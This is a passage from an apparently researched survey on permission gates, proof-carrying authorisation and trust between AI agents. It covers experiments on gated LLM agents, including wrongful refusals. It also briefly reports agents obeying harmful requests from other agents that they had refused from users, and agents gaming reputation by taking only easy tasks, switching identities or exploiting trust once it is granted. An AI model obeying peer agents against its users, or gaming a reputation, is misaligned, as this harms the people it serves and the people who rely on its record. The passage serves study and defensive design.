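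This looks less favourable if one "yes" can cover several changes. Under that rule, about 223 of the original airline changes were permitted, and the gate cut permitted changes by roughly half. Safe completion still rose significantly, by 12 points, which suggests that many of the lost changes were unnecessary. In retail, where the agent made nearly as many changes as before, the gain in safe completion shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7, which is not statistically significant.

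An agent can also pass many of the airline tasks without making any changes. When Yu and colleagues put Llama-3.3-70B behind the same gate, it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, yet the share of tasks it passed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of its 117 successes therefore involved no change. A gate would probably improve results less in a system where most tasks require changes.

### Wrongful refusals and lost work

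Yu and colleagues looked for wrongful refusals, in which the gate blocks an action that the policy permits. They examined 109 calls that it would have refused in conversations that the agent had passed without the gate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered 57 of these calls permitted. In 48 of those, the dispute was again whether each change needs its own confirmation. Most of the other nine were mistakes by Claude, but the gate had wrongly refused some requests to upgrade the cabin on a basic economy booking. The policy allows such upgrades if the flights stay the same, but NOMOS had applied the rule against modifying flights too broadly.

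A refusal can also end a task that the agent could have finished. In one conversation, the customer approved a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then apologised and passed the case to a human instead of asking the customer to confirm again.

Hand-written gates can also help an agent finish its tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates for the airline tasks. Each gate reads the database before a change and returns a reason if it blocks the change. With the gates, the share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat test with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain. The share for gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.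 The gates improved completion by blocking changes that would have left the database in the wrong state without causing an error message.

The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls that each gate blocked with the correct solution to the task. None of the 161 calls that the cancellation gate blocked were part of the correct solution, but 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate blocked were. An overall improvement can therefore hide a gate that is almost always wrong.

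Gates brought no benefit in eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject many prohibited requests. The agent passed 37 of 64 runs with the gates and 40 without them. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gates help when three conditions hold: the tools would carry out a prohibited request, code can decide from the database whether the request is permitted, and the tasks tempt agents to break the rule. Even then, an agent may not recover from a refusal. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

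In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes out which sequences of tool calls are acceptable. For a refund, the policy might require the agent to list past transactions first, then send money only to somebody on that list, in the amount shown there. Code enforces most of the policy, but another model has to judge some conditions, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document.

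Sapien reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly. Across four models, agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark than without a policy. On a sample of longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some of the wrongful refusals happened because the policy's author could not see the data. For instance, one policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

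Whether an agent recovered from a refusal depended on the alternatives it had. Tiffany and colleagues report that agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry in the full Toolathlon task set. In AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call, because most of these refusals blocked the one action that the task needed. Sapien also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, largely because the model needed about two and a half minutes to write the policy.

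NOMOS shows how much more a fixed rule can limit useful work. Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with policies meant to stop agents from following instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. Under these rules, agents could generally act only on people, files and addresses that the user had named. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell by 5 percentage points in the travel tasks, 8 in banking, 22.5 in general office work and 76 in the tasks using Slack, a workplace messaging service. The drop was largest in the Slack tasks because they often require the agent to act on something it found in a message. Agents that cooperate across organisations routinely act on things they find, as when Amy uses a program that SURF has published, so such a rule could make much of their work impossible.

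### Why one study found no benefit from gates

Im tested gates on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, using two models, four arrangements and three repetitions, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The first arrangement had no gate. In the second, the gate recorded its objections but let every change through. In the third, the gate sent its objections back to the agent, which could make up to two corrections before the change went through regardless. Only the gate in the fourth arrangement could block a change, and blocking one ended the conversation.

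The blocking gate had no statistically significant effect on forbidden changes compared with no gate. The most favourable result was for gpt-4.1-mini on airline tasks, where 11 pairs of matching conversations had a forbidden change only without the gate and 4 had one only with it. For gpt-4.1 on retail tasks, Im found that 17 decisions about whether to change the database were correct without the gate but wrong with it, while only 4 were wrong without it but correct with it. That difference was not significant either after Im corrected for the number of tests.

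The most likely explanation is that a gpt-4.1-mini model, rather than fixed code, made the gates' decisions and received only a shortened version of the conversation. This version contained the 20 most recent messages, each cut off after 800 characters, and it shrank to eight messages if the total was too long. In one retail conversation, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool result. The gate never received it, repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because the status was unconfirmed, and finally ended the conversation. In another, the shortened version left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. About 59% of retail tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results. Im traced the fault in these two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains or rerun the test with a repaired gate.

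The gates in the other studies looked up the facts they needed. Reddy and colleagues had theirs read the database directly, and the NOMOS gate kept a record of facts from full tool results. These gates also returned each refusal to the agent, which could then try something else, and they intervened far more often than Im's blocking gate. The NOMOS gate refused 226 calls in 250 airline conversations, while Im's ended only 15 of 540 conversations, although some agents also gave up after its objections.

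Some of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Missing confirmations caused 61% of the NOMOS gate's refusals of airline calls, but Im's measure does not count these if the task required the change. Forbidden changes occurred in under 1% of retail conversations, so a gate could improve almost nothing there by that measure. The airline test was also so small that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Im's result is therefore good evidence that a gate without the right facts can be useless or harmful, but weak evidence against gates that have them.

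A JustAct payload would avoid the fault in Im's gate, because the actor has to attach every message that the permission test needs. Nobody would have to guess which parts of a long conversation matter. But the actor would have to find those messages, and none of these experiments measured how often a language model would find the right ones.

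## Waiting for proof before accepting a peer's action

An agent that takes an action must first search for a payload that passes the permission test, but the agent that receives the action only needs to run the test once. A cautious agent uses this advantage by relying on a peer's action only after seeing proof that it was permitted.

For example, Bob wants to count the St. Antonius patients who have agreed to let others process their data. He writes a program that filters the patient list. The hospital does not want to run Bob's untrusted program on its own machines, so SURF runs it, and the hospital then counts the entries in the filtered list. If St. Antonius is cautious, it first asks SURF for the action that produced the filtered list, and checks four things:

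1. Every message in the payload carries its author's signature, and SURF has signed the action itself.
2. The agreement that SURF named is still in force.
3. The rules in the payload, taken together, do not make `error` true.
4. The action has the effect of writing the filtered list.

If all four hold, the hospital starts counting. It still doesn't know whether SURF ran Bob's program correctly, because the rules cover who may read and write the data but not what the data contain.

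This check protects St. Antonius because it comes before the hospital relies on the list. It would not prevent harm done by the action itself, such as deleting a dataset. To prevent that, a cautious agent must act as a permission gate, controlling something the actor needs, such as the data store, and requiring proof before releasing it.

### Proof-carrying authentication

Long before JustAct, *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) proposed leaving the hard part to the requester, for computers that share resources across organisations. Appel and Felten wanted a logic general enough for every organisation to define its own security rules in it. No algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in such a logic, but checking a finished proof is simple, so they made the client build the proof and the server check it.

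In their example, a client called Alice wants to read the file `foo` on a file server. A certification authority, which vouches for who owns which cryptographic key, is also involved. The server starts with three assumptions: it trusts the authority about keys, it knows the authority's own key, and Alice controls the reading of `foo`. "Controls" has an exact definition:

$$A \text{ controls } F \equiv (A \text{ says } F) \rightarrow F$$

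In other words, if Alice controls a statement, she can make it true by saying it. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The server tells Alice the assumptions that are relevant to her.
2. Alice obtains a certificate, signed by the authority, that a particular key is hers.
3. She signs the request "read foo" with that key.
4. She builds a proof from the three assumptions and the two signatures, and sends it with the request.
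5. The server verifies the signatures and checks each step of the proof. The authority says the key is Alice's, and the server trusts the authority about keys, so the key is Alice's. The request carries that key's signature, so Alice says "read foo". Alice controls that statement, so the server lets her read the file.

The theorem took 84 words and its proof 123. The rules of the logic, excluding those for arithmetic, fit into 46 lines. A small checker is valuable because a bug in it could let a false proof through, whereas a bug in Alice's software would normally just get her request refused.

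JustAct divides the work in a similar way, but its payload contains the rules and facts instead of a step-by-step proof. The receiver works out their consequences by running the Slick interpreter. Alice's proof is addressed to one server and starts from that server's assumptions, whereas a JustAct payload starts from an agreement that all the agents share, so the same payload can justify an action to all of them.

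### Why a proof stays good

A proof would be of little use if later events could overturn it. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that a stated message stays stated, and that a permitted action stays permitted while its agreement stands. For an action *a* that was permitted earlier, and any later state *c′* of the system, this means:

$$permitted(c', a) \Leftrightarrow based(c', a)$$

The proof assumes that the system never loses a statement or an action once it exists, and every change the prototype allows satisfies this assumption. Agents may forget a statement, but they cannot undo the fact that its author issued it.

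This result is not trivial, because adding a rule to a valid Slick policy can make the policy invalid. Suppose that, an hour after SURF acts, Dan issues the rule `error if surf reads Data`. SURF's action would fail the test if this rule were in its payload, but it isn't, so the rule doesn't affect the action and St. Antonius doesn't need to know about it.

Observers who have seen very different sets of statements therefore reach the same verdict. The hospital may have seen only the statements in SURF's payload and an auditor hundreds more, but both run the same test on the same messages. Statements can also travel over slow and unreliable networks, because an agent's knowledge of them never goes out of date.

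However, an agent's knowledge of the agreements can go out of date. If St. Antonius has not heard that the agents withdrew an agreement, it may accept an action that SURF took after the withdrawal. It may also wrongly reject an action that SURF took while the agreement was in force, if the proof arrives after the withdrawal. To avoid this, the hospital needs to know when SURF acted and which agreements were in force then, but the payload alone doesn't include either. The numbered times in the 2025 version of JustAct would have helped.

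Durability also makes mistakes harder to undo. St. Antonius cannot withdraw an authorisation it has stated. A second statement cancelling the first would not help, because an actor could leave the cancellation out of the payload. The agents would have to change the agreement instead, as they did when SURF regretted releasing its counting program without conditions.

Appel and Felten give authors more control by letting them issue statements that expire at a set time, or that hold only if the author has not revoked them. For revocable statements, the author regularly publishes a short-lived list of those revoked, and the client's proof fails unless it includes a current list without the statement on it. Shorter-lived lists make revocations take effect sooner, but the author has to publish them more often.

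### The patients named in SURF's proof

Other agents accept a payload because they can read it, which is a problem if it contains secrets. In one JustAct scenario, the St. Antonius hospital wants to let SURF process patient data without requesting a new authorisation each time. It sends SURF a statement that authorises tasks based on patient consent, as confirmed by agents the hospital trusts. The statement has to list the patients whose consent matters, so it names Billy, Wally and Berty.

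If SURF uses this statement to justify an action, the statement becomes part of the payload. Anyone who checks the action then learns that these three people are patients at St. Antonius. The hospital can send the statement to SURF and not to Bob, but if Bob then asks SURF for proof, SURF must either reveal the names or leave Bob unconvinced. SURF also has to know the names to check that its own action is permitted.

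Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest three remedies but develop none in detail. The simplest is for St. Antonius to state only that there is sufficient consent for a task, and to keep the details of each patient's consent in its own records. This requires no new technology, and Brane already hides the reasons for its authorisations in a similar way. But the payload would then prove only that the hospital said there was sufficient consent, not that the patients had agreed. The hospital would probably also have to make a new statement for each task, which is the work it wanted to pass on to SURF.

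Alternatively, a trusted checker could read the sensitive statement and tell everyone else only whether the action was permitted. St. Antonius would have to trust the checker to keep the names secret, and the other agents would have to trust its verdict. Appel and Felten describe a similar arrangement for a disk controller that is too simple to check proofs itself and accepts signed verdicts from a server instead. They warn that the server should not sign anything that could later become false. In JustAct, the checker could follow this advice and certify that the payload is valid and that its messages are real statements, since neither fact can change. The receiver would look up the agreement for itself.

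This arrangement hides the names from Bob but not from SURF. To hide them from SURF too, St. Antonius could propose an action and withhold the sensitive part of the payload. SURF would then have to act on trust, without knowing whether it was itself still well-behaved. An automated checker could take in the full action and output only the verdict. If it ran on trusted hardware, a protected part of a computer that resists tampering and can keep its data secret, it might reduce the need to trust a person or organisation.

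The most ambitious remedy is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. SURF would prove a claim of the form

$$\exists w : permitted(c, a_w) \land effect\text{-}of(a_w, e)$$

where *w* stands for the secret statements, *a<sub>w</sub>* is the action whose payload includes them, and *e* is the effect SURF wants. Bob would learn that suitable statements exist and that SURF knows them, but not what they contain. He would not have to trust a checker.

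However, whoever builds a zero-knowledge proof normally needs to know the evidence, so SURF would still learn the names if it built the proof. St. Antonius already knows its patients and could build the proof instead, but then SURF would again depend on the hospital for each action. Other cryptographic methods compute on data while it stays encrypted, or let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. Curie, a system for sharing medical data, checks some of its policies on encrypted data. But it distributes its policies in advance, so unlike JustAct, it can't change who may authorise what while the system is running.

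All these methods require translating the policies into a suitable cryptographic form, and they make checking more work, which weakens the main advantage of waiting for proof. Esterhuyse and colleagues point to work on zero-knowledge proofs for Datalog, the logic language on which Slick is based, so the translation seems feasible, but they do not measure how much work it would take for Slick.

The best remedy depends on whom the agents trust. If they accept the hospital's word about consent, a coarser statement is enough. If they do not, but can agree on an independent checker, the checker is probably easier to build than a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is most useful when no such checker exists.

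### What current agent protocols can prove

Several recent protocols let an AI agent prove to agents from other organisations who it is, what it is authorised to do and what a user has approved.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card for agents with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who broke into the operator's systems could not substitute different code without invalidating the card. Each of the agent's skills and tools also has a signed credential that no other agent can use. Authority can only shrink as it passes from one party to another, so if the developer did not allow an agent to make payments, the operator cannot add that permission. Zou and colleagues call this a positioning paper and leave the detailed security proofs and performance tests to later publications, so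 there is no evidence yet of how well the design works in practice.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system, running since March 2026, in which an agent carries a signed "authorization envelope" that sets out what it may do. In Kroehl's example, a shopping agent may place orders but not use the shop's administrative functions. It is limited to 20 requests an hour, between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, and to a maximum value per transaction. The envelope expires after three months, and its issuer can revoke it sooner. The system compares a proposed action with the envelope and issues a signed verdict, which anyone can recompute. As in JustAct, two honest checkers with the same information should agree. The other party still decides whether to go through with the transaction.

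Kroehl also wants outsiders to be able to check whether the operator of a marketplace or consortium follows its own published admission rules. The proposed test combines five conditions:

- Enough time has passed since the scheme's thresholds became final.
- Enough participants rely on the scheme.
- These participants belong to enough independent clusters.
- No single participant has too much of the voting weight.
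- No single cluster has too large a share of the total.

Whoever measures all this could dishonestly report a false result. Kroehl's answer is to publish the data in a form that lets anyone repeat the calculation. That removes the need to trust whoever does the calculation, but the result still depends on the data. Kroehl tries to make fake participants harder to use by judging independence from the pattern of endorsements between participants instead of from what they declare about themselves. But the conditions describe the participants as a group, and it is not obvious how anyone could use them to check that an operator followed its rules when dealing with a particular applicant. A single organisation also runs the registry for now.

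Payments need more specific proof, because a merchant has to know that the customer authorised the agent's purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked records, a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a payment mandate for the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. The specification also sets out what each party must verify.

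AP2's overview includes the question of how a merchant can be sure that a request reflects the user's true intent, without errors or "hallucinations" by the agent. A mandate helps only partly. It can show that a user authorised a certain purchase, so the merchant can refuse an order that doesn't match. But if the agent misunderstood the user and the user approved its choice without noticing, the mandates would still be valid.

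Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain where this limit comes from. They divide an automated decision into the user's intention, the program meant to carry it out, the input and the output. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can certify that

$$Output = Program(Input)$$

Such a certificate would fill a gap in the hospital's check by letting SURF prove that it ran Bob's program on the patient list. It would not show that the program does what Bob intended. Similarly, technical tools can show where data came from, but not that the source was right. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report that really comes from the named website but is wrong about the rain.

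The same limit applies to an agent built on a language model. It might prove its identity, its authority, its spending limit and even which model produced its decision, but none of this shows that the decision was sensible. An agent that books a flight to the wrong city, within its budget and during permitted hours, can still prove that it was allowed to make the booking.

### Delay

The permission test may take only milliseconds, but gathering the evidence can take much longer. In *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002) measured the delay in a working version of Appel and Felten's idea (this is Michael Schneider, not the Fred Schneider who studied monitors). In their example, a professor puts exam answers on a web page that only students in the course may read, and only after 8 p.m.

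A student's software requests the page, and the server replies with a statement to prove. The software can't yet prove it, so it asks the server who may read the page, then gets a certificate from the registrar showing that the student is taking the course. It then builds the proof and sends it to the server, which checks it and returns the page. The researchers left the time condition out of their measurements.

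| Situation | Time to load the page |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 seconds |
| Student has already proved access in this session | 0.18 seconds |
| Student's software has stored all the facts it needs | 0.6 seconds |
| Typical new page on a site the student has visited | 1.0 seconds |
| First visit, with nothing stored | 3.2 seconds |

Each further link in a chain of delegated authority would add about 0.6 seconds, because the software would have to find what was missing, fetch it and try again. These figures come from a prototype on old computers, and Bauer and colleagues thought their proof-building program was more than ten times slower than necessary. A modern version would be much faster, but it would still have to contact several organisations one after another.

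An actor can avoid part of the delay by sending the proof with the request instead of waiting for the receiver to ask for it. Bauer and colleagues estimated that this would save about 0.2 seconds on a typical page. It would not shorten the time St. Antonius takes to decide whether to authorise something, which is probably the delay that matters most in the hospital example.

### When two agents wait for each other

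Two cautious agents can also block each other. Suppose St. Antonius will share its data only if SURF shares its own, and SURF sets the same condition. If each waits for the other to issue an authorisation first, neither ever will. Neither breaks a rule, because doing nothing is always allowed.

Conditional statements can solve this problem, but not if both sides use them. In simplified form, the two statements would be:

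```
hospital shares if surf shares.
surf shares if hospital shares.
```

Slick starts with no facts, so neither of these rules can apply, and neither side shares unless one agent drops its condition. SURF can safely drop its condition once St. Antonius has issued its conditional statement, because the hospital cannot take that statement back. As soon as SURF states `surf shares` without a condition, a payload with both statements makes both facts true. SURF still runs the risk that the agents change the agreement before it can use the hospital's data.

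The problem is harder when the agents are waiting for each other to act. If a buyer will not pay before delivery and the seller will not deliver before payment, a conditional promise does not remove the risk of going first. A third party, such as one of Ligatti and colleagues' monitors, can break the deadlock by holding the payment until the goods arrive. However, both sides must then trust the third party, and they may have asked for proof to avoid relying on trust.

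### Valid proofs under faulty rules

Like a self-check or a gate, a cautious agent will accept a harmful action if the rules wrongly permit it. The hospital's consent statement seems to contain such a mistake. According to the text that accompanies it, SURF has to make sure that there is sufficient proof of the patients' consent. But in the 2026 revision of JustAct, the printed rule for trusted consent is, in simplified form:

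```
trusted consent for Task if Reporter is trusted
 and Reporter says (Patient consents to Task).
```

The condition mentions a patient, but the conclusion records only the task. If a trusted agent reports that Billy has consented, there is "trusted consent" for the whole task. The next rule looks for patients without trusted consent, but it can only check the task, so Billy's consent would apparently count for Wally and Berty too. Recording the patient's name in the conclusion would correct this particular fault.

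Waiting for proof would not reveal the mistake, because every observer who ran the test would get the same wrong answer. Someone who read the payload might still notice that it contained only one patient's consent. With a zero-knowledge proof, the other agents could not see the rule or that consents were missing, so the method that best protects the patients' names would also make this kind of mistake harder to find.

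## Trusting peers without checking them

When demanding proof every time is impractical, an agent can accept a peer's action on the assumption that it is permitted. *Trust* here means this decision to skip the check, whatever the agent thinks of the peer's character. Esterhuyse and colleagues do not work out when this is sensible, which depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm it would prevent.

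### When trusting costs less than checking

Suppose St. Antonius hospital is about to use a patient list that SURF has filtered. The filtering was prohibited with probability *q*, and if it was, using the list would cause the hospital harm *L*. A check costs *c* and detects a violation with probability *d*.

If the hospital trusts SURF, its expected loss is *qL*. If it checks, it pays *c* and still suffers the harm whenever the check misses a violation, for a total of *c + q(1 − d)L*. Trusting is therefore cheaper when

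$$qL < c + q(1-d)L \iff q \times d \times L < c$$

The product *qdL* is the harm that a check prevents on average. Setting it equal to *c* gives the break-even harm:

$$L^* = \frac{c}{q \times d}$$

With *c* = 2, *d* = 0.95 and *q* = 1%, the break-even harm is about 211. The hospital should check SURF if the harm at stake is greater than that, and otherwise trust it. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

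*L* should count only the harm that the check can still prevent, including harm further along the chain. As *PCM* (2026) points out, a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent after it, and a signature proves only who made the claim. If Amy builds statistics on the hospital's count and others build on hers, one unchecked mistake could cause a lot of harm.

Wrongful refusals make trust more attractive. If a check refuses a share *r* of permitted actions, and each such refusal loses value *v*, checking loses an extra *(1 − q)rv*. With *r* = 5% and *v* = 20, the break-even harm rises from 211 to about 315. JustAct's test should rarely refuse wrongly if the hospital knows which agreements are in force, but language models acting as judges often do.

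### Estimating the risk from a peer's record

The hospital can probably estimate *c* from experience, but *q* is harder because it depends on how SURF behaves. A common method is the Beta estimate, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced in 2002 and named after the probability distribution behind it. It starts with two numbers, *α* and *β*, which work like imaginary permitted and prohibited actions and represent the hospital's opinion before it has any evidence. The hospital then adds the actions it has checked:

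$$1 - q = \frac{\alpha + good}{\alpha + \beta + good + bad}$$

An agent with no prior opinion can set both *α* and *β* to 1, which is called a uniform prior. This gives the version in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), where the estimate is *(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)*. With the same *c* and *d* as before, the results are:

| Record of checked actions | Estimated *q* | Break-even harm |
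|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4 |
| 20 permitted | 4.5% | 46 |
| 200 permitted | 0.5% | 425 |
| 200 permitted, 1 prohibited | 1.0% | 214 |

Each clean action raises the break-even harm by about 2.1. A single violation after 200 clean actions halves the break-even harm, and SURF would need about 200 more clean actions to restore it.

The prior matters most when the record is short. If St. Antonius knows that institutes like SURF break the rules about once in 100 actions, it could set *α* to 99 and *β* to 1. The break-even harm would then be 211 before SURF's first action and about 253 after 20 clean ones.

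This method assumes that a peer's behaviour stays the same. Many systems instead give old evidence less weight, which helps an agent notice changes but limits how far it can trust anyone. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) does this for language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly, so their trust in a partner always stays between 1/12 and 11/12. If the hospital used the same limits, its estimate of *q* could never fall below 8.3%, and it would check every action with more than about 25 at stake, even after years of good conduct.

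*Deliberative Curation* (2026) applies forgetting to agents that vote on the contents of a shared knowledge base. While an agent is inactive, both of its counts shrink by the same proportion. Its estimate stays the same but rests on less evidence, so new evidence changes it more.

### Why some checks must continue

An agent that stops checking a peer gets no new evidence about whether the peer's actions are permitted. If St. Antonius accepts SURF's next 500 actions unchecked, it should not count them as permitted just because nothing seemed to go wrong, since an unauthorised read of patient data may leave no visible trace. SURF might also become less reliable during that time, for example if it installs faulty software or an intruder takes over its systems. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), which helps language-model agents judge peers by their past interactions, acknowledges the risk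 of relying too much on a peer that was reliable before.

The hospital can limit the risk by checking a random share *p* of SURF's actions. If SURF began to break the rules with every action, the hospital would catch it after an average of

$$\frac{1}{p \times d}$$

actions. Checking 5% of actions costs only 0.1 per action, but about 20 violations would get through before the hospital caught one. Checking 25% costs 0.5 per action and lets about three through. The checks have to be random, because a peer that could predict them could behave well only when it expected one.

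### A model of partners who stop checking

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied this trade-off with a game. Two players meet for an average of 50 rounds. In each round a player can cooperate, which costs it 1 and gives its partner 2, or defect, which costs and gives nothing. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25. The players use five strategies:

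- **Always cooperate** and **always defect** ignore what the partner does, so they never pay for checks.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, which means checking every round.
- **The trusting cooperator** plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then always cooperates and checks with a probability of only 25% per round. If it catches the partner defecting, it returns to tit-for-tat.
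- **The trust exploiter** also plays tit-for-tat until it reaches the same threshold, but then always defects.

Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 per round. Two trusting cooperators also earn 0.75 each per round for three rounds, then about 0.94 because they check less often. But a trusting cooperator facing a trust exploiter loses 1 per round for about four rounds before a check reveals the defection.

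Han and colleagues calculated how a population of 100 players would change if players tended to copy strategies that earned more and occasionally tried another at random. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when a check cost between 0 and about 0.3, though they tied with tit-for-tat when checks were free. When checks were very expensive, most players always defected. Adding the two trust-based strategies to the game increased cooperation over a wide range of checking costs.

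A moderate checking rate worked best, because frequent checks wasted money and rare ones gave exploiters more time. When checks were cheap but trusting players rarely checked, the population cooperated less than it would have without any trust-based strategies.

Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs while keeping the cost of checking the same. In games of about 20 rounds, always defecting was most common when the stakes were very low, because checking cost too much relative to the benefit of cooperating. Trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes, and exploiters dominated when the stakes were 1,000 times the normal level. In longer games, trust survived over a wider range of stakes, because many rounds of cooperation made up for the few in which an exploiter cheated.

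This exposes a weakness in the simple threshold, which treats *q* and *L* as independent. If higher stakes tempt a peer to cheat, *q* rises with *L*, and a record of small transactions makes large ones look safer than they are. The model is pessimistic in assuming that exploiters know exactly when their partner starts to trust them, but optimistic in assuming that checks never fail. Because it contains no real agents, its results can suggest which strategies might succeed but not which ones language models use.

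### How language-model agents trust each other

Language-model agents may trust their peers too readily. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out harmful requests from another agent, including models that had refused the same requests from a user. The experiment measured whether agents obey each other, not whether they check each other's work.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured checking directly, using a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. An agent can pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password frees the whole team, while a wrong one eliminates the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents used the same model, and the fourth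 was a script that gave right or wrong answers as Chen chose.

The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the first condition, the model had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | No memory | Script always right | Script wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
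| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. These totals include checks on teammates that used the same model, so they reflect trust in the whole team as well as in the script. A mistake in the first game made most models more careful in later games but did not change Sonnet's total.

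The models' checking depended on when the script failed, not just how often. When the script failed in two consecutive games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the script's puzzle, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. A Beta estimate of the script's reliability would be the same in both cases without forgetting, and with forgetting it would be lower for the spread-out failures, because one of them was more recent.

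Too much checking hurt survival in this game. Across the conditions in which the script failed at least once, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks and survived only 43.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of Gemini's eliminations happened because nobody had submitted a password. But the game penalizes hesitation heavily, while St. Antonius can often wait a day without much harm. Chen also ran only five to ten series of games per condition with memory, and the scripted partner never tried to exploit the others' trust.

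In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models choose the right checks. They wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three decisions about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. The prompts stated the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

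Models often paid for tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios the best first choice was not to test the partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Models also skipped some tests that were worth buying; Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42.

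Some models also passed up chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, or rely on one adviser. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but would show only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with a similar trade-off, Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving 14 times and Haiku 4.5 took it every time, while Sol never did. Yet Sonnet bought the same kind of information in all seven comparable scenarios that offered it as an explicit audit.

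These results suggest that at least one current model can make such decisions well when it knows the odds. In a real system, an agent would first have to estimate them.

### Reputation and how agents game it

When St. Antonius has no record of its own for a new partner, it has to rely on what others know. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define *reputation* as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each agent sets for the task at hand. Reputation helps estimate *q*, but every agent has its own *c* and *L*. If SURF's reputation implies a *q* of 0.5%, Amy might sensibly trust it with 100 at stake, while the hospital checks when it could lose 5,000.

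Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents with good reputations more freedom and placing spending limits and mandatory oversight on the others. This gives agents a reason to fake a good reputation, for example by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. An agent with 200 clean actions has an estimated *q* of 0.5%, but if all 200 were harmless reads of public data, the record is weak evidence of what it would do with patient files. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, so that success in one kind of work does not count as evidence about another.

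An agent can also create new identities to praise itself, criticise competitors or escape a bad record. With a uniform prior, a new identity benefits any agent whose violations outnumber its permitted actions. A more generous prior makes switching identities more useful. If strangers start with *α* = 99 and *β* = 1, an agent with 20 clean actions and one violation would look safer under a new name (a *q* of 1.0% instead of 1.7%).

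*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes two older defences. Sporas gives newcomers the lowest possible reputation, so nobody gains by starting again under a new identity. Advogato measures how much trust can flow to an agent from a few known members, which limits how many fake identities can get in. Both disadvantage honest newcomers. Hospitals and research institutes can instead admit only organisations whose legal identity they have confirmed.

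The most patient way to abuse trust is to behave well until the stakes are high, as the trust exploiter does in Han and colleagues' model. After 200 small, clean transactions, a peer using the illustrative threshold would accept an action with 400 at stake without checking it. Forgetting old evidence does not help, because the recent evidence is good too. The hospital could keep separate records for small and large actions, and check large ones more often than the formula indicates. The prospect of a later penalty may also discourage such betrayals.

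### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the identities of AI agents and feedback about them on public blockchains. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other chains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and feedback records from three chains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
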